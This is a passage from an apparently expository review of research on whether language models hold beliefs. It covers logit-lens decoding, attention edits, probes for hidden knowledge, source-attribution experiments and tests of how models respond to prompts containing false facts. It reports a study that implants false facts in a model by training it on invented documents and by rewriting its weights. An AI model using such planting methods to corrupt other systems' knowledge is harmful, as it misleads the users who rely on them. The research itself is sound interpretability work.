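where logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)), and α and β are fitted constants. A higher degree of belief must therefore make "yes" more likely. This restriction matters, because a sufficiently complicated formula could encode almost any behaviour in one number.

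Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate in a setting that hadn't been used to fit the formula. Weaker models often changed their decisions when the same choice appeared as a bet.

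The belief we infer depends partly on the particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each beginning. About half of the variation in the answers was due to differences between the beginnings. Two runs of the same weights can therefore act on different beliefs, so it is risky to infer what "the model" believes from one prompt.

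These results weaken one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for examining a model's internals, which was their doubt that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs. Behaviour does seem to reveal them in capable models making this kind of decision. But the cases were uncertain events, and in none did a stored fact conflict with a false statement in the prompt.

Role-play is also a problem for this method, because a model that consistently played a conspiracy theorist could give 16 answers that fit a single degree of belief. The method would then measure the character's belief rather than the model's. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their predictions and still deny that the model believes anything. They present their method as a counterpart to work on a model's internals, because it specifies the behaviour that an internal mechanism would have to explain.

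## Judging a claim about what the model believes

A measurement in a conflict experiment can easily lead to a claim about what the model knew or believed. The table lists five such claims about the iPhone prompt, along with the observation usually behind each, the conclusion that observation supports, and a test that could support a stronger one.

| Claim | Observation | Warranted conclusion | Missing test |
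|---|---|---|---|
| "The fact is decodable at layer 8" | The lens ranks "Apple" highly at the final "by" | The vector carries information that the unembedding turns into "Apple" | Keep the iPhone and ask about another relation |
| "This head affects the answer" | Changing the head's attention to "Google" changes the answer | This answer depends on that connection, at least under the edit | Make the same edit after a true statement |
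| "The model knew Apple but said Google" | The model answers "Apple" without the false sentence and "Google" with it | The model can produce "Apple", and the prompt led it to produce "Google" | Check whether other answers still fit Apple while the false sentence is present |
| "The edit restored the model's belief" | Memorised answers become more common | The edit put "Apple" ahead of "Google" in this output | Ask questions whose answer is neither company's name |
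| "The model believes the document" | The model answers "Google" | The document changed the answer | Challenge the answer, and see whether later decisions rely on it |

### Decodable facts and influential heads

The logit lens decodes tokens rather than claims, so a high rank for "Apple" at layer 8 has more than one possible explanation. The model may have recalled who developed the iPhone, or the vector may only reflect that texts about iPhones often mention Apple. A prompt with a different relation, such as "The screen of the iPhone was made by", would help separate these explanations. If "Apple" ranks just as highly at layer 8 for the new prompt, the original result probably reflects the general association. If it ranks much lower, the original result is better evidence that the model recalled the specific fact. Neither outcome shows that the model treats the fact as true, since "Apple"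 can also rank highly when the text denies that Apple made something.

An attention head can affect the answer without carrying information about who made the phone, as the copy-suppressing head L10H7 in GPT-2 small probably does. Strengthening L10H7 on a prompt that correctly names Apple would test this. If "Apple" became less likely, the head's influence on the iPhone prompt would not be evidence of a belief about the iPhone.

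### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

The claim that the model knew Apple but said Google implies that it had the right answer and failed to give it. The best-known evidence for such failures comes from questions with no false statement in the prompt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks candidate answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

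An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its intermediate vectors. If an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. Their internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's vector for a question together with a candidate answer. The external scores were the probability of the model writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The probe gave the highest K for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged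 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranked both versions of the right answer, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong candidates. However, the question contains the word "Volvo", so it has the same fault as the Nintendo prompts. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

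These results show that the models' vectors contain information that separates right from wrong answers better than their output probabilities do. They don't show that the models treat the right answers as true, because the probe learned from labelled examples and might use information that the models use differently. Gekhman and colleagues note that they tested only one wording of each question, though their definition covers every paraphrase. They also note that they didn't test related facts together, such as that Paris is the capital of France and that Paris is in France, and that sampling took so much compute that they used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

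Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on the model's vectors distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. But subtracting the "NO" logit from the "YES" logit gave an AUC of 0.89. The difference was higher for valid conclusions, but the "YES" logit was larger than the "NO" logit even for invalid ones.

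Subtracting a single constant, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mostly by shifting the logits in the same way. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the logits' AUC.

But a shifted threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. Their K depends only on the order of the answers to a question, and adding the same constant to every candidate's logit difference between "True" and "False" wouldn't change that order. A bigger problem is that Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models wrote free answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes on internal vectors. A probe on question-and-answer pairs might therefore succeed partly by detecting what right answers tend to look like. Training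 a text-only classifier on the same candidates would show how much of the 40% remains after accounting for visible features of the text.

A third explanation is that models can express the facts, but only in some contexts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models with different phrasings and with relations asked in either direction. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but often failed to recall them. The paper suggests that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that appears hidden. This fits the behaviour of Qwen3-14B on conflict prompts, where changing the wording raised the share of memorised capitals from 0 to 95%.

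*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such failures by supplying the first token of the right answer and checking whether the model completes it. For example, after a false statement about India's capital, one could start the answer with "New" and see whether the model adds "Delhi". As a control, the paper also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. Most conflict datasets can't support this test because their answers are only one token long.

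Finding both answers in a vector doesn't show which one the model believes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the correct option and another to find the option the model was going to choose. Both worked, and they often disagreed, so the correct answer can be readable in a vector even when the model gives a different one. In the invented example, Apple can be found without a lens. The final odds were 20 to 1 against Apple, so it kept about 5% of the probability that the two companies shared. The model's ordinary output already shows that much support for Apple, so there is no reason to call it concealed knowledge.

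### What an edit can restore

The attention edit in GPT-2 small works by suppressing "Google", which moves "Apple" up from second place without strengthening it. The edit is therefore weak evidence that the model holds a belief about Apple. It works whether "Apple" ranks second because the model recalled the fact, because it associates Apple with phones, or because the product's name contains the company's name.

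The position of the edited heads also matters. L10H7 and L11H10 are in the last two of the model's 12 layers, so very little computation remains after them. An edit there can change which word comes out, but it comes too late to change what the model recalled in earlier layers. The two-run method of Li, Chen and Tong edits heads that come before those that determine whether the model copies or recalls, so there is better reason to think it restored recall. But its evaluation counted answers to direct questions, and a model that now answers "Apple" might still place the developer of the iPhone in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters.

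### When the answer follows the document

A model could in principle come to believe a document. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model's beliefs might change within a conversation as the prompt supplies new information. They suggest that some beliefs should perhaps persist despite it, but leave open how much stability belief requires. The answer "Google" alone doesn't show whether the model has changed its belief about the iPhone or is only following the text for now.

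Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this difference with 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They told Llama 3.3 70B each fact in a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. They then gave it tasks that depended on the fact but didn't ask about it. For the cake fact, it had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted model generally used the false fact in such tasks, though less reliably in practical tasks when the fact was absurd.

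However, the model often abandoned the false fact when challenged. Its answers matched the fact less often when Slocum and colleagues told it to answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the fact, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Linear probes also distinguished facts given in the prompt from ones the model had learned in training. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model's underlying belief hadn't changed.

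The debates are the strongest part of this evidence because the second model only pointed out contradictions. An instruction to reason from first principles competes with the instruction in the system prompt, so a model that simply follows the most recent instruction would also drop the fact. People also give up beliefs when somebody argues well against them, so a single lost debate wouldn't show that the model had no belief. The result is more informative when compared with training. After the researchers trained the same model on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false fact, it usually kept to that fact under all three kinds of pressure, unless the fact was blatantly false.

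### Asking the model for its source

One might also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models produce their replies to this question. The study used four models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and 155 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and similar subjects. The researchers told each model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model to name the source as either "context" or "knowledge".

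| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

The experiments use the key-value cache. As a model processes a text, it stores each token's key and value vectors so that later tokens can attend to them. The stored vectors for the words "What is the capital of France?" depend on which document came before them. An experimenter can therefore replace the stored vectors for some of the words in a conversation without changing the words themselves.

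In one set of edits, the researchers let the model answer, then removed the document's part of the cache or replaced it with that of another document, and then asked for the source of the answer. The reply never changed in any of the four models, though it should have if the model had worked it out by comparing the answer with the document. After a replacement, the models could still quote the new document word for word, so the edit had worked. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that said the capital was Paris also never changed the reply to "context".

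Next, they took pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the cached state of the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the document unchanged. The reported source followed the copied state in 100% of cases, in all four models and in both directions. Copying the state from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. Since the answer was "Paris" in both runs, the model can't have produced its reply just by checking the answer against its stored facts. The reply depended on something the model had cached while it was answering.

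Copying only the question's state often worked too, but not reliably. In OLMo 3.1 32B, when the other document stated the right answer, it changed "knowledge" to "context" in only 30% of cases, and copying only the answer's state never did. The information therefore seems to be spread across both states, in proportions that vary between models.

To find what part of the state mattered, Afendulev and colleagues averaged the difference in value vectors between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

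d = mean(V_supporting − V_irrelevant)

V → V ± α · d

In the two smaller models, an α of 3 reversed 98.9 to 100% of the replies, while random vectors of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. At an α of 1, the average difference that occurs naturally, the edit reversed between 0 and 43%, depending on the model and the document. These results alone don't show whether the direction matters in unedited runs. The researchers also transferred only the components along such directions, for keys as well as values, from one run to another without enlarging them. This changed 97.9% of the replies in OLMo and all of them in Qwen. When they copied the full state but restored those components, almost no replies changed.

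The same value directions also influenced the answers. When the researchers applied them while the model was answering, with an instruction that favoured the opposite source, 51 to 85% of answers switched between the document and memory. So the state that determines which source the model reports has some connection with which source it uses.

Most of these percentages cover only runs in which the unedited model gave the answer and source shown in the table. These made up 92 to 100% of runs, or 81 to 82% for OLMo 3 7B with irrelevant documents. Results were nearly as consistent on longer Wikipedia passages, where at least 98.4% of "context" replies stayed the same when the document changed and at least 97.2% followed the copied state. The researchers used one wording of the source question and tested the value directions only on the smaller models. They do not claim that models report their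 sources accurately in general or in ordinary retrieval systems.

Afendulev and colleagues also can't tell whether the stored state represents that a document contained the answer or that the model used the document to answer. The difference matters in the first row of the table, where the document gives Paris as the capital and the model would have answered Paris without it. The model outputs "context", which is correct only if it copied the answer rather than recalling it.

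The source a model reports is less informative about its beliefs than it first appears. Someone who says "I read it in the newspaper" may believe the story or doubt it. Similarly, a model that answers "Tokyo" and names the document as its source may believe the document, or may just be following an instruction to use it.

### Applying the four criteria

Most conflict experiments were not designed to test for belief, and they have gaps when judged by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. The choice of prompts partly guarantees accuracy, because a model scores 100% on plain prompts if researchers keep only the facts it answers correctly. If the added statement is always false, a state that marks the true answer looks the same as one that marks the memorised answer or the answer that wasn't in the prompt. Making half of the added statements true would separate these.

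Coherence remains almost untested, because a prompt that ends before a single company name yields only one comparison between two tokens. It doesn't show how the model would judge "Apple did not develop the iPhone" or "Apple developed the iPhone and Sony developed the PlayStation". Filtering for known facts doesn't help, because the filter usually also checks only one wording. Pythia-160M clearly failed at coherence, since adding a negation to the false statement barely affected its answers, though the largest Pythia model did much better.

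The evidence so far mostly counts against a single representation of truth that holds across topics and wordings. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's lens readings at the subject were strong for vehicles, where the product's name tends to contain the answer, but weak for arts and entertainment. The heads that mattered most in GPT-2 small also changed with the topic. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the memorised answer was most readable at the words for the relation ("was developed by"), not at the subject. Turning the prompt into a question reversed which answer led on average in Pythia. A decoder or edit fitted to one topic and wording would therefore need adjusting for another. A better decoder might still find a single representation in places researchers haven't looked.

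Attention edits come closer to meeting the criterion of use than any other, since they show that a connection influences an output. But they show this for only one output, usually the next token, whereas a belief about who developed the iPhone should also affect the model's answers about the company's headquarters, founders and repair service. Moreover, an edit often changes a route for copying a word, and such a route can't be true or false.

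### The case for a belief reading

The evidence for belief looks stronger when taken together. Halawi and colleagues found that in some models, intermediate layers favour the right answer before false examples take effect. Editing attention can bring back the memorised answer, so the stored fact evidently remains available while the model answers from the context. For some facts, models also give the same answer across many paraphrases, a condition of Saynova and colleagues' strictest test. A stable, correct state that survives a contradiction and can still determine the answer would have much of what we expect of a belief.

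The early predictions are the weakest part of this argument. The criterion of use requires a belief to guide what the model does, and an early prediction that later layers override did not determine the output. One would have to show that it still influences something else, such as another answer in the same conversation. The causal effects show influence, but on a single word, and often by suppressing a competing word. Stability across paraphrases is better evidence, because a shortcut tied to one wording is unlikely to produce it, but this evidence comes from prompts without a conflict. When a prompt contained a false statement, rewording the question could change the answer almost completely. The model may have no settled belief, or it may have one but interpret some wordings as asking what the text claims and others as asking what is true.

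These three kinds of evidence also come from different models and different tasks. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) looks for several of them in the same models, to test an indicator of consciousness that requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and monitor them. The paper defines a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to a prompt. If the prompt says that New York is the capital of France, "Paris" and "New York" are competing beliefs.

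The team measured the strength of each belief while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B reasoned about a question. They took a vector from the reasoning, inserted it in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned an answer, such as Paris, the vector counted towards that answer. They averaged over layers and positions to get a dominance score for each answer. The table shows medians of the memorised answer's score minus the context answer's score.

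| Text before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer in a neutral remark | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false statement | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false statement, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false statement, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The false statement had a much larger effect than a mere mention of the same word. A more reliable source increased the effect, though only slightly in Llama. Simple copying wouldn't explain why *Britannica* had a larger effect than Reddit. The model's final answer also tended to be the one with the higher score.

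To test for causation, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues modified the model's reasoning by adding a vector that encoded the losing answer. They report success rates of 66.7 to 85.4% on the factual questions, compared with 50% by chance. An intervention counted as a success if it moved the gap between the two logits in the expected direction. The rates show an influence on the answer but not how often the answer changed, since a fall in the gap from 3 to 2.9 would count as a success even though the answer would stay the same.

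In a final experiment, the models were given 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to the dominance score of one of the answers, without an explanation of the labels, and then had to label new questions. On the factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48% of the time and Llama 46 to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. Injecting a vector for the false answer raised Gemma's use of the highest label for that answer from 17% to 47%, so the labels depended on the model's internal state as well as the text. The researchers call this preliminary evidence of self-monitoring. They don't claim that the models are conscious, and they don't know how monitoring might update a belief.

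This is probably the best evidence so far that internal states about two conflicting answers respond sensibly to the prompt and affect what the model says. Whether those states are beliefs depends largely on the definition of belief. A model that writes "the user claims it is New York, but that is wrong" also represents New York. The averaging reduces the effect of such passing mentions, but a model could still score high if it were only supposing an answer or planning to give the one the user wants. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues chose their definition to avoid confusing belief with truth, but it doesn't require the model to treat anything as true.

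### A test with several answers at once

A stronger test would apply one edit and check many consequences of the fact. The table shows how the results could differ between two edits made after the model reads the false sentence about Google and the iPhone. One edit only lowers the score of the word "Google", and the other changes the internal state that all the answers depend on.

| Question | If the edit only suppresses "Google" | If the edit changes the underlying state |
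|---|---|---|
| iPhone was developed by | Apple | Apple |
| The company behind the iPhone is | Apple | Apple |
| The company that developed the iPhone has its headquarters in | Mountain View | Cupertino |
| Is it false that Google developed the iPhone? | No | Yes |
| Who should repair my iPhone, (A) Google or (B) Apple? | A | B |
| Which company does the first sentence name? | Apple or another word | Google |

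Most studies ask questions like the first two, which can't separate the explanations. The next three can, because their answers don't contain the suppressed word. The last question is a control. Changing the model's belief about the iPhone shouldn't stop it from reading the sentence, so an edit that leaves it unable to name Google has damaged something else.

The experiment would need a model that answers every question correctly without the false sentence, which rules out GPT-2 small. The researchers would use other facts to choose the heads and the strength of the edit, and would decide in advance which positions it covers, since the questions differ in length. They would also run the questions with the false sentence but without the edit. If the unedited model already recommends Apple for the repair, that would be evidence that it hadn't come to believe the false sentence, because the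 sentence changed only the name it gave and not the decisions that depend on it.

The experiment should check whether the answers change together. Suppose the edit changes each of five answers, counted separately, for 80% of the facts. If the changes were independent, all five would change for only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the facts. If they all depended on the same state, the figure could be close to 80%. Some facts may be easier to shift than others, which would also raise the figure. The experiment therefore needs a comparison with equally strong edits to other heads.

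The results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that many edits would fail. They also tested a method that rewrites a model's weights to replace one fact with another, and it often installed one consequence of the new fact but not the rest. Even their most successful method, training on invented documents, left some contradictions. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

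Each question should have its own run. If the model wrote "Apple" earlier in the conversation, its later answers could agree with one another because they follow from that word, even if the edit changed nothing else.
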